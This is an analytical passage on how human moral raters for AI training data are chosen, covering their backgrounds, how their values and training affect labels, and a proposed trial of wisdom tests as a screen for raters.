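The moral raters for *MFTCXplain* were five graduate students, who labeled 3,000 tweets in four languages. Before starting, they took the personality and moral values questionnaires mentioned earlier and answered questions about their politics, religion and income. The researchers did not use the answers to screen anyone out. Two students labeled the Portuguese tweets, but English, Italian and Persian had one rater each, so agreement between raters can't be measured for those three languages.

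For *MM-SCALE*, Park and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Applicants also had to complete a task showing that they understood the acceptability scale and could state whether the picture, the text or both had decided their rating. Workers earned about $12 an hour. An approval rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. It is a reasonable check on diligence, but most of those tasks probably had nothing to do with ethics, so a worker with a high rate could still judge moral questions badly.

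The table gives the backgrounds of the raters in all six projects. The details for Anthropic and OpenAI come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of companies' public documents.

| Project | Moral raters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | All in the United States; about 80% aged 45 or younger; over 70% with a degree |
| OpenAI, 2022 | 40 people; 53% in Southeast Asia, 17% in the United States; 75% under 35; 90% with a degree |
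| Trager and colleagues, 2022 | Five undergraduates; more liberal and from wealthier families than the average American |
| Ziems and colleagues, 2022 | 186 people in the United States; 25% conservative-leaning |
| *MFTCXplain*, 2025 | Five graduate students with a mean age of 29 |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 | Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain |

None of these six projects selected its raters for wisdom, intellectual humility or the quality of their moral reasoning.

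### How far raters' values change their labels

If wisdom scores are related to values, screening raters for wisdom would change the mix of values among them. That matters only if raters' values affect their labels, and several studies suggest they do.

In *Whose Values?* (2025), people labeled the values expressed in social media posts, such as achievement or humility. For eight of 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted how they labeled posts for it. For some of the eight, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it. At the usual significance threshold, chance would produce about one such result in 19. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. For example, an ambitious rater may read a post about a long day at work as a boast, while another rater reads it as a complaint.

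Individual ratings also agreed poorly with the consensus. One person's ratings had a rank correlation of only .26 with the average of everyone else's. That was 29% higher than the correlation between two individuals, which must therefore have been about .20. Much of this disagreement may be noise, and the study doesn't show how much of it is due to raters' own values.

Raters' political affiliation had mixed effects on their labels. Republicans in the same study were more likely than others to see six of the values in a post, including humility and self-directed thought. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labeled comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their affiliation was related to how they classified a comment's subject (χ² = 22.85, p < .001), but had no significant effect on whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted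 being vaccinated.

A chi-square value grows with the number of labels, so 22.85 alone doesn't show that the effect was large. Democrats and Republicans who labeled the same comments reached a kappa of .51 on the subject, the same as all raters together, which suggests that the effect was small. But these labels were not moral judgments, and party might matter more if raters were asked whether refusing a vaccine is selfish.

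*Just a strange pic* (2025) covers a task closer to moral rating, in which raters judged the safety of AI-generated images and could explain their answers in comments. They gave higher harm ratings when their comments expressed concern about care, equality or purity (regression coefficients of .79, .76 and .85). Raters agreed slightly less when comments expressed concern about care or purity (a coefficient of .04 for each). However, the comments and ratings came from the same people looking at the same images, so a disturbing image could cause both the comment and the high rating, even if every rater had the same values.

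There is less evidence about culture. In the *MFTCXplain* data, tweets labeled as about authority make up 15% of the words in Persian and 1% in Italian. This difference could be cultural, but the tweets came from different sources and each language had only one labeler, a student. A different student might have produced quite different figures for Persian.

Hiring a mix of men and women, young and old, may not balance raters' moral views. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relation between raters' demographic traits and their scores on a moral values questionnaire, and grouped raters by their questionnaire answers instead. Political leaning may be a better guide to these views than age or gender. In Ziems and colleagues' data, liberal-leaning raters put more weight on care and fairness than on the other moral foundations, while conservative-leaning raters weighted all five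 more evenly.

### What training and agreement filters remove

Training also changes labels, sometimes by a lot. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people with the same written instructions judged whether each of 150 texts moralized. Two student assistants with a few months' experience labeled 23–24% of the texts as moralizing. Three researchers who had worked on the project longer averaged 38% and agreed more with each other than the students did.

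The researchers attribute this to their definition of moralizing, which is broader than the everyday one. If that is right, the experienced people were better at applying the definition, but not necessarily at judging morality. Training makes sense when a project needs everyone to use "moralizing" in the same technical sense, but less so when a developer wants to know what thoughtful people think of Rosa, because raters may learn to give the trainer's opinion.

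Trager and colleagues warned that trying to maximize agreement can suppress natural differences in moral sentiment, and told their students to be consistent without ignoring their own beliefs. But they then chose the final five partly by reliability, so students who held closely to their own beliefs may have been less likely to stay.

Admitting only raters who agree with the developer can screen out a minority view without selecting for more careful raters. Suppose that 70% of applicants share the developer's moral outlook and give the developer's answer to a contested question 80% of the time. The other 30% are equally careful but give that answer half the time. If the developer admits everyone who matches its answers on at least seven of ten such questions, it will admit about 88% of the first group and 17% of the second. The minority's share falls from 30% of applicants to 8% of raters.

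A model trained on their choices will then be more certain of the majority view. Anthropic's preference model gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores, Δ, corresponds to the probability p that a person prefers the first reply:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

In the example, the share of people who give the developer's answer to a new contested question rises from 71% to 78%, so Δ rises from 0.90 to 1.25. No one could tell from the labels that this greater confidence came from hiring. The developer could avoid much of the problem by testing applicants only on clear cases, where a wrong answer is more likely to come from carelessness than from a different outlook.

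Even as a test of carelessness, agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. In the tweets that *Learning Moral Diversity* analyzes, 23 trained raters marked the authority foundation in only 14% of their labels, so someone who never marked it would match a randomly chosen label about 86% of the time. This person's ordinary kappa would be 0, which would reveal the problem. But Trager and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa that compensates for rare labels, and on that measure the same person would score 2 × .86 − 1 = .72.

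Other filters remove items instead of people. Park and colleagues tested how well one rater's ordering of two actions matched the ordering by the other two raters. The match rose from 72% to 80% when they left out actions whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.0. They used this filter only to check their results and kept the contested actions in the dataset. A developer who applied it to training data would lose Rosa's case, because its ratings of 5, 2 and 4 have a standard deviation well above the cutoff. The model would then learn from easy cases, and its training data would not show that people disagree about hers.

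Discussion can clear up mistakes. The two students who labeled the Portuguese tweets for *MFTCXplain* talked through their disagreements, resolved some misunderstandings about the task, and agreed more afterwards. But one student could also give in to the other because the other sounds more confident, and readers cannot tell from the final labels whether a student corrected a mistake or gave in.

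Park and colleagues used a model for a similar purpose. When its rating differed from a person's by at least one point, the software asked the person to confirm their answer. This happened for 24% of the actions, and people changed their rating in only 6.9% of those cases, so the model had little visible influence on the ratings. People might have changed more ratings if the prompt had been more insistent or if they had been worried about their pay.

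Some projects keep the disagreement instead. Ziems and colleagues show how a chatbot that says it smokes marijuana to relax could prompt one rule against breaking the law and another in favor of any medical treatment that works. A developer can train a model on both rules, along with information about who holds them, but would still have to decide what the model should do when the rules conflict.

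### Human labels, written principles and labels from models

Companies now disclose less about their raters than they did in 2022. Chalkidis examined public documents on six families of language models from five companies, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The early documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were fairly detailed. In 2023, for example, Meta described testing workers for its Llama 2 model on their reading, their writing and their answers to questions on sensitive topics, though these tests may have applied only to people who wrote sample replies.

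Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI chose its raters for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms hire and manage the workers, who compare replies and test the models for weaknesses. Google reports considering gender, age and ethnic diversity in some projects. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen models contain nothing on hiring.

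One reason may be that companies rely less on human labels. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, but reported a year later that models had generated most of the training data for Llama 3. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts from written principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model produces replies that follow these principles, and the replies help train the final model. People still make the moral choices, but they make many of them when writing the principles rather than when rating single cases.

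Companies may still use human raters even though they disclose less about them. Chalkidis cites news reports since 2023 of companies outsourcing such work around the world, mainly to poorer countries, and suggests commercial secrecy as another possible reason for the reduced disclosure. The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not explain how the companies used human data in training, or whether they used any. Outsiders therefore can't calculate, for models up to August 2025, what share of the moral training signal came from crowdworkers, hired specialists, written principles or other models. Meta's statement about Llama 3 doesn't provide this share either, because it covers all kinds of training data, including mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers.

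A small share of human labels can also have a large effect. If 10,000 human comparisons train a model that then scores a million generated replies, there are 100 scores for every comparison. A bias shared by the raters would spread to all the scores.

If a developer relies mainly on written principles, the people who write them may matter more than the raters. Chalkidis describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults helped draft a set of principles. A model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. A developer that chose a small group of writers instead could test them more thoroughly than it tests raters. By the earlier estimate for the BWP, coding the answers would take about 50 hours for 20 candidates, compared with 2,500 hours for 1,000 applicants.

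## Whom each test would select, and how a wisdom screen could be tested

None of the projects just described used a wisdom screen, so nobody has observed how one would affect a panel of moral raters. Published correlations allow a rough forecast, because choosing people for their wisdom scores also changes the panel's average on any trait that correlates with those scores.

### The selection arithmetic

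Suppose that a developer admits the share p of applicants who score above a cut-off z, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the panel's average score will be

i = φ(z) / p

standard deviations above the mean, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at the cut-off. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and the height is .1755, so i is 1.755. For the top quarter i is 1.27, and for the top half it is 0.80.

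If a test correlates with a trait at r, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test will average r standard deviations above the mean on the trait. Selecting a panel by the test therefore shifts the panel's average on the trait by r × i. The table shows these shifts for the top tenth of scorers on two tests, using the correlations that Glück and colleagues found in Austria.

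| Trait | 3D-WS, r | Shift | BWP, r | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | .59 | +1.04 | .37 | +0.64 |
| Handling one's own emotions (self-rated) | .63 | +1.10 | .28 | +0.48 |
| Self-acceptance | .37 | +0.65 | .00 | +0.01 |
| Empathy | .26 | +0.46 | −.01 | −0.02 |
| Inductive reasoning | .22 | +0.39 | .10 | +0.18 |
| Vocabulary | .14 | +0.24 | .13 | +0.22 |
| Age | −.17 | −0.30 | −.16 | −0.28 |

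About nine in ten people on a 3D-WS panel would be above the applicants' median in openness, compared with three in four on a BWP panel. The spread in openness on the 3D-WS panel would also be about 16% smaller than among all applicants.

An age shift of −0.30 is about five years in this sample. If the developer used only the cognitive dimension, which correlated with age at −.39, the panel would be about 11 years younger than the applicants. Glück and colleagues suspect that the many reversed statements demand extra mental effort, which would put older people at a disadvantage. The BWP's correlation with age is almost as large as the 3D-WS's, but it is not statistically significant because fewer people had BWP scores.

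Education is harder to put in the table because the researchers compared three levels of schooling. Their test statistics imply that education accounted for about 4% of the variance in 3D-WS scores, 8% in BWP scores, and 14% in scores on the BWP criterion of value relativism.

These forecasts assume that scores follow a bell curve, that the relations between them are linear, and that applicants resemble the Austrian volunteers. The last assumption is the weakest, because a more varied group of applicants would probably show larger correlations and larger shifts than the volunteers did.

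The BWP figures are also imprecise, because they come from at most 94 people. The correlation with openness could plausibly be between .17 and .53, which implies a shift of 0.30 to 0.93 standard deviations. Empathy could shift by up to a third of a standard deviation in either direction. The correlations that Staudinger and colleagues found in Berlin imply larger shifts in ability, 0.51 for logical reasoning and 0.60 for vocabulary, so a developer can't assume that selecting raters with the BWP would leave their average ability unchanged.

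The openness and empathy scores come from questionnaires, so part of the 3D-WS panel's lead may arise because its members describe themselves generously on both tests. The panel's real lead in openness could be well below 1.04.

### Values

In 2008, soon after the death of the right-wing politician Jörg Haider, Judith Glück's team asked people in Carinthia to nominate wise people. Some of the nominees had been close to Haider. The researchers would never have considered him or his associates wise, so they began to wonder whether people, including psychologists, simply project their own values onto wisdom. *Wisdom and value orientations* reports four studies prompted by that question.

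In three of the studies, 703 people in total described their own values and then those of a very wise person. To some extent, they projected their own values onto the wise person. Right-wing participants imagined a wise person who cared more about achievement and power than the one left-wing participants imagined. But people also gave the wise person values they did not hold strongly themselves. Those who scored low on benevolence (care for the people close to them) rated the wise person higher on it than themselves, by 1.24 standard deviations of the difference. In the last study, right-wing participants ranked security first among their own values, but put benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ahead of it for the wise person.

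The remaining study used the Austrian sample of 170, including the 47 nominees, and compared people's actual values with six measures of wisdom. Three were questionnaires, one was the BWP, and two were coders' ratings of interviews about difficult events. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 3D-WS correlated significantly with six of the ten values, and the ASTI, the self-transcendence questionnaire, correlated with five. One interview rating correlated with self-direction. The BWP, the SAWS and the other interview rating did not correlate significantly with any value. The shifts below again assume that a developer admits the top tenth.

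| Value | 3D-WS, r | Shift | BWP, r | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .33 | +0.58 | .26 | +0.46 |
| Benevolence | .26 | +0.45 | .06 | +0.10 |
| Universalism | .24 | +0.42 | −.07 | −0.13 |
| Conformity | −.25 | −0.44 | −.06 | −0.10 |
| Security | −.34 | −0.59 | −.15 | −0.26 |
| Power | −.36 | −0.63 | −.22 | −0.39 |

The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so the table shows how much people care about each value relative to the others. A 3D-WS panel might care about security as much as other people do but care more about everything else.

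Some of these correlations follow from the content of the test items. The 3D-WS, for example, includes items on compassion, so people who value benevolence are bound to do fairly well on it. The researchers accept that wisdom tests may reflect their creators' values to some extent.

The tests differ most clearly from people's expectations of the wise on tradition. Participants consistently imagined a wise person as somewhat more traditional than themselves. Yet no wisdom measure correlated with the tradition scale, and a single item about preserving time-honored customs correlated at −.29 with the BWP and −.16 with the 3D-WS. Given the BWP correlation, a panel selected for high BWP scores would average half a standard deviation lower on that item.

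A panel selected with the 3D-WS would probably lean to the political left, though this is an inference. In the last study, universalism correlated at .33 with the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale, which is drawn partly from the 3D-WS, and at −.37 with right-wing orientation. If universalism were the only link between wisdom scores and politics, wisdom scores would correlate with right-wing orientation at about −.12 (.33 × −.37), and the top tenth of scorers would average 0.2 standard deviations further left than the average applicant. Other values, such as security, could widen this gap. All the data come from German-speaking countries, where the political spectrum differs from the American one.

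### Social class

A panel's class background matters too, because many items concern money, work and family obligations. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) proposes that working-class people reason more wisely about interpersonal conflicts because they depend more on close relationships and face more uncertainty.

Their first study used SWIS scores from 2,145 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom had taken part in developing the scale. States with a higher average social class had lower average scores (r = −.39). A correlation between state averages can be much larger than the one between individuals, because averaging removes most personal differences. Among individuals, the correlation between SWIS scores and class, measured by income and education, was only about −.10 (converted from the published test statistic). The top tenth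 on the SWIS would therefore average about 0.18 standard deviations lower in class than the applicants as a whole.

People also reported less wise reasoning when they had higher status than the other person in the conflict. They tended to feel less close to that person, which accounted for about 14% of the effect.

The second study used coders rather than self-report. They scored what 199 adults from one Michigan county said about letters to an advice columnist (the abstract's figure of 299 seems to be a misprint). People who had not been to college scored over 0.4 standard deviations higher than those who had, after adjustment for gender, length of answer and cognitive ability.

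However, a wisdom screen would use the unadjusted scores, which may differ a great deal from the adjusted ones. People without college scored 1.4 standard deviations below those with postgraduate degrees on tests of knowledge and vocabulary. Each standard deviation on those tests was associated with a wise reasoning score about 0.36 standard deviations higher, so the knowledge gap alone would lower the scores of people without college by about half a standard deviation. Their unadjusted scores may have been no higher than those of the postgraduates.

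Education made no significant difference when the same people discussed conflicts between groups in a foreign country. If the class difference is real, it may affect how raters judge Rosa's family but not how they judge a post about immigration.

### Calm, decisive and spiritual raters

The Austrian researchers did not use the SD-WISE, but the crowdworker survey by Jeste and colleagues gives a rougher idea of whom it would select. People with higher total scores tended to report better mental health and well-being, so a panel of top scorers would probably be happier than the applicants as a whole. It would also be calmer and more decisive, because emotional regulation and decisiveness are two of the test's six original components, which had medium-to-large associations with overall wisdom.

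The 28-item version awards points for spirituality, so it would favor spiritual applicants more than the original 24-item version would, even though spirituality had a weaker association with overall wisdom than the other components did. Women and older people scored higher on spirituality, so the longer version would also admit somewhat more of them.

Choosing the seven-item version to save time would not avoid the problem. A correction by Thomas and colleagues shows that this version includes "My spiritual belief gives me inner strength." They preferred it to an item about the soul after death, partly because it had more to do with belief than with religious archetypes. That item alone can make a firm unbeliever's average across the seven items 0.57 points lower than a firm believer's.

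### From panels to labels

Little research directly connects wisdom scores with moral judgments. *Individual differences in level of wisdom are associated with brain activation* analyzed data from 39 adults who answered dilemmas in a brain scanner, including whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers. They had about 12 seconds to answer each question, which is closer to a moral rater's pace than a BWP interview. In people with high SD-WISE scores, brain activity differed less between moral and nonmoral dilemmas, but more between dilemmas that involved personally harming someone and those that did not.

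The researchers also examined whether SD-WISE scores were associated with utilitarian answers, those that produce the most good overall. A study of 39 people can reliably detect only correlations of about .44 or more, so it could easily miss one of the size a developer should expect. Even an association would not show who judged better, since philosophers disagree about the right answer to the footbridge dilemma. The other direct evidence is the weak correlation of −.11 between SWIS scores and one-sided explanations of other people's behavior.

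Any other claims about the panels' labels are inferred from the panels' traits. For example, *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that in three large samples, people who gave utilitarian answers to both dilemmas they read had less empathic concern than others. A 3D-WS panel would have higher empathy, so it might include fewer consistent utilitarians. But people who rejected the utilitarian answer both times were not unusually empathic. The difference seems to lie at the low end of the empathy scale, so raising a panel from average to high empathy might change little.

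The BWP could favor raters who are reluctant to condemn. Its coders give credit for accepting that people have different values. In Berlin, BWP scores correlated at .25 with a "judicial" thinking style. Staudinger and colleagues cite Robert Sternberg's suggestion that wise people are judicial in the sense that they care more about understanding why people act as they do than about calling those actions good or bad. Such a rater might give Rosa a 3 and write a thoughtful paragraph about her.

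There are reasons to doubt this. A person can understand why a father hits his son and still rate the act a 1. The questionnaire for the judicial style also covers evaluating and comparing, which moral raters have to do. Because value relativism makes up only a fifth of the BWP score, an applicant with firm opinions can still pass by scoring well on the other criteria.

The SWIS gives credit for seeking compromise, but selecting for this would probably affect labels even less. People's compromise scores in two different kinds of conflict correlated at only .16. Raters selected on the compromise items alone would average just 0.28 standard deviations higher on the same items for another kind of conflict, and going from a conflict to judging a stranger is a bigger change than going from one kind of conflict to another.

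Even a modest link with severity could matter on contested items. Suppose, purely for illustration, that BWP scores correlate at −.20 with a general tendency to call acts unacceptable. The top tenth would then be 0.35 standard deviations less severe. If half of all applicants would call Rosa's act unacceptable, about 36% of the panel would. When three raters vote, the chance of a majority against her is

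3q²(1 − q) + q³,

where q is the share who call the act unacceptable. It falls from 50% to about 30%. For an act that 95% of applicants would condemn, it falls only from 99% to 97%. A developer who checked the new panel on obvious cases would notice almost nothing.

The table gives a plausible guess for each test. No study has tested the last column.

| Test | Likely panel | Possible effect on labels |
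|---|---|---|
| BWP | Open, educated people with large vocabularies and little liking for fixed rules | More middling ratings of contested acts |
| 3D-WS | Open, somewhat younger people who give low priority to power and security | Harsher on cruelty, milder on disobedience |
| SD-WISE | Calm, happy, decisive people, more of them spiritual in the 7- and 28-item versions | Fewer middling ratings; some change on religious questions |
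| SWIS | Agreeable people, very slightly lower in income and education | Little change |

### The case for a wisdom screen

Even a weak test can be useful for selecting raters. If a wisdom score correlated at .20 with the quality of moral ratings, 64% of applicants who scored in the top tenth would rate better than the median applicant, compared with 50% of applicants chosen at random. A few prolific people can produce most of a dataset, as about 20 crowdworkers did for Anthropic in 2022, so choosing slightly better raters would affect many labels.

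Current filters, such as approval rates and agreement with the developer's staff, have little evidence behind them either. A wisdom test at least covers qualities that matter in moral judgment, such as considering other people's perspectives.

The shift in values may not be a bias that needs removing. Participants on the left, in the center and on the right all imagined wise people as benevolent, universalistic and self-directed, so a developer could more easily defend a panel with those priorities to a wide public than one that merely shares the staff's opinions. This argument supports the 3D-WS more than the BWP, whose scores were largely unrelated to benevolence and universalism. The argument is weaker for security and tradition, where political groups differ more.

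These are good reasons to test a wisdom screen. They would justify using one only if the scores predict better ratings, and no published trial seems to have examined that.

### The missing trial

A trial could recruit 500 moral raters through a developer's usual channels, without any wisdom screen. Everyone would take all four tests, with three problems for the BWP and three conflicts for the SWIS. They would also complete a work sample, a short version of the job with perhaps 30 items. The researchers would then randomly assign 100 raters to training and leave the rest untrained.

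All 500 would rate the same 200 new items, then rate them again a month later in a different order. They would also explain their ratings for 20 of the items. Some would remember a few of their earlier answers, but probably not many out of 200.

All 400 untrained raters do the work, so the researchers can study selection without turning anyone away. They can calculate afterwards how the top tenth on any test performed and compare that with the average of all 400, which shows what random choice would achieve. Training needs its own group because it changes people instead of choosing among them. The researchers should publish their cut-offs and main comparisons in advance, because with four tests and many possible cut-offs, some combination will look good by luck.

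A second random division of the raters would measure the effect of faking. Before testing, half would be told that high scores lead to further paid work, which would have to be true, and the other half that their scores have no consequences. If a questionnaire predicted good ratings only among raters whose scores had no consequences, a developer could not use it for hiring.

The BWP would be the main expense. At the Austrian team's rate of about €32 per transcript, coding 1,500 transcripts would cost about €48,000. Glück and colleagues tried to save money in earlier studies by using written answers or fewer coders, but neither worked well.

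### Which criterion could count

The trial also needs a way to tell good ratings from bad ones. There is no agreed standard for hard moral cases, but several partial checks are possible.

Repeating the items shows how consistent each rater is. Inconsistency is a fault, since nothing about Rosa has changed in a month. But consistency alone proves little, because a rater who gives every item a 3 is perfectly consistent.

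Pairs of items would be more informative. In one version, Rosa's father is about to lend her brother money. In another he is not, and everything else is the same. A third version keeps the loan but changes the brother's name. Careful raters should respond to the loan and ignore the name. For each rater, the researchers could calculate

D = R − N,

where R is the average change in the expected direction when a relevant fact changes, and N is the average size of the change when only an irrelevant detail does. Someone who rates at random gets a low D, and so does someone who always answers 3.

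The developer can't decide alone which facts are relevant. A rater who believes that children owe their parents the truth regardless of money has a principled reason to ignore the loan. So the trial should use only pairs for which panels with different moral and political outlooks agree on the direction of the change. This leaves out the most contested questions, so D would measure attention to morally relevant facts, not good judgment as a whole.

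The written reasons could show whether raters had noticed the important facts. Coders should check each explanation against a list of facts in the item, without knowing the rater's test scores. They should not score it for humility or balance, because people who do well on the BWP would then get credit twice for the same way of talking.

Agreement with the majority is a poor criterion because it would count every minority view as an error. Training a model on each panel's labels and comparing the results would show how much the choice of panel matters, but someone would still have to judge which model was better.

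### How many raters and how much gain

The number of raters needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists) is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the sampling error of a correlation nearly constant. For a correlation of .20 this gives 194 raters, and for .10 it gives 783.

The trial needs more than 194 raters because it examines four tests, which makes a false success by chance more likely, and because the criterion will contain error. If D has a reliability of .70, a true correlation of .20 will appear as about .17. Detecting that smaller correlation with a stricter threshold for the four tests requires 394, so the design has 400 untrained raters. With 100 trained raters for comparison, the trial could also detect a training effect of about 0.31 standard deviations.

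A trial of this size could miss a correlation of .10, but the loss would be small. At that correlation, the top-scoring tenth would be only 0.18 standard deviations better than randomly chosen raters, and 57% of them would be above the median. The developer would have to test ten applicants for every place to get that improvement.

A wisdom test should also add something to the work sample, which is cheaper than the BWP and closer to the job. If the two correlate with the criterion at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at r₁₂, the best combination of them has a validity of

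R = √((r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)).

Suppose that the work sample has a validity of .40, the wisdom test has a validity of .20, and the two correlate at .20. Their combined validity would be .42. The top tenth of applicants on the work sample alone would average 0.70 standard deviations above applicants chosen at random, and the top tenth on both combined would average 0.73 above. With the BWP, the developer would have to interview every applicant to gain that extra 0.03.
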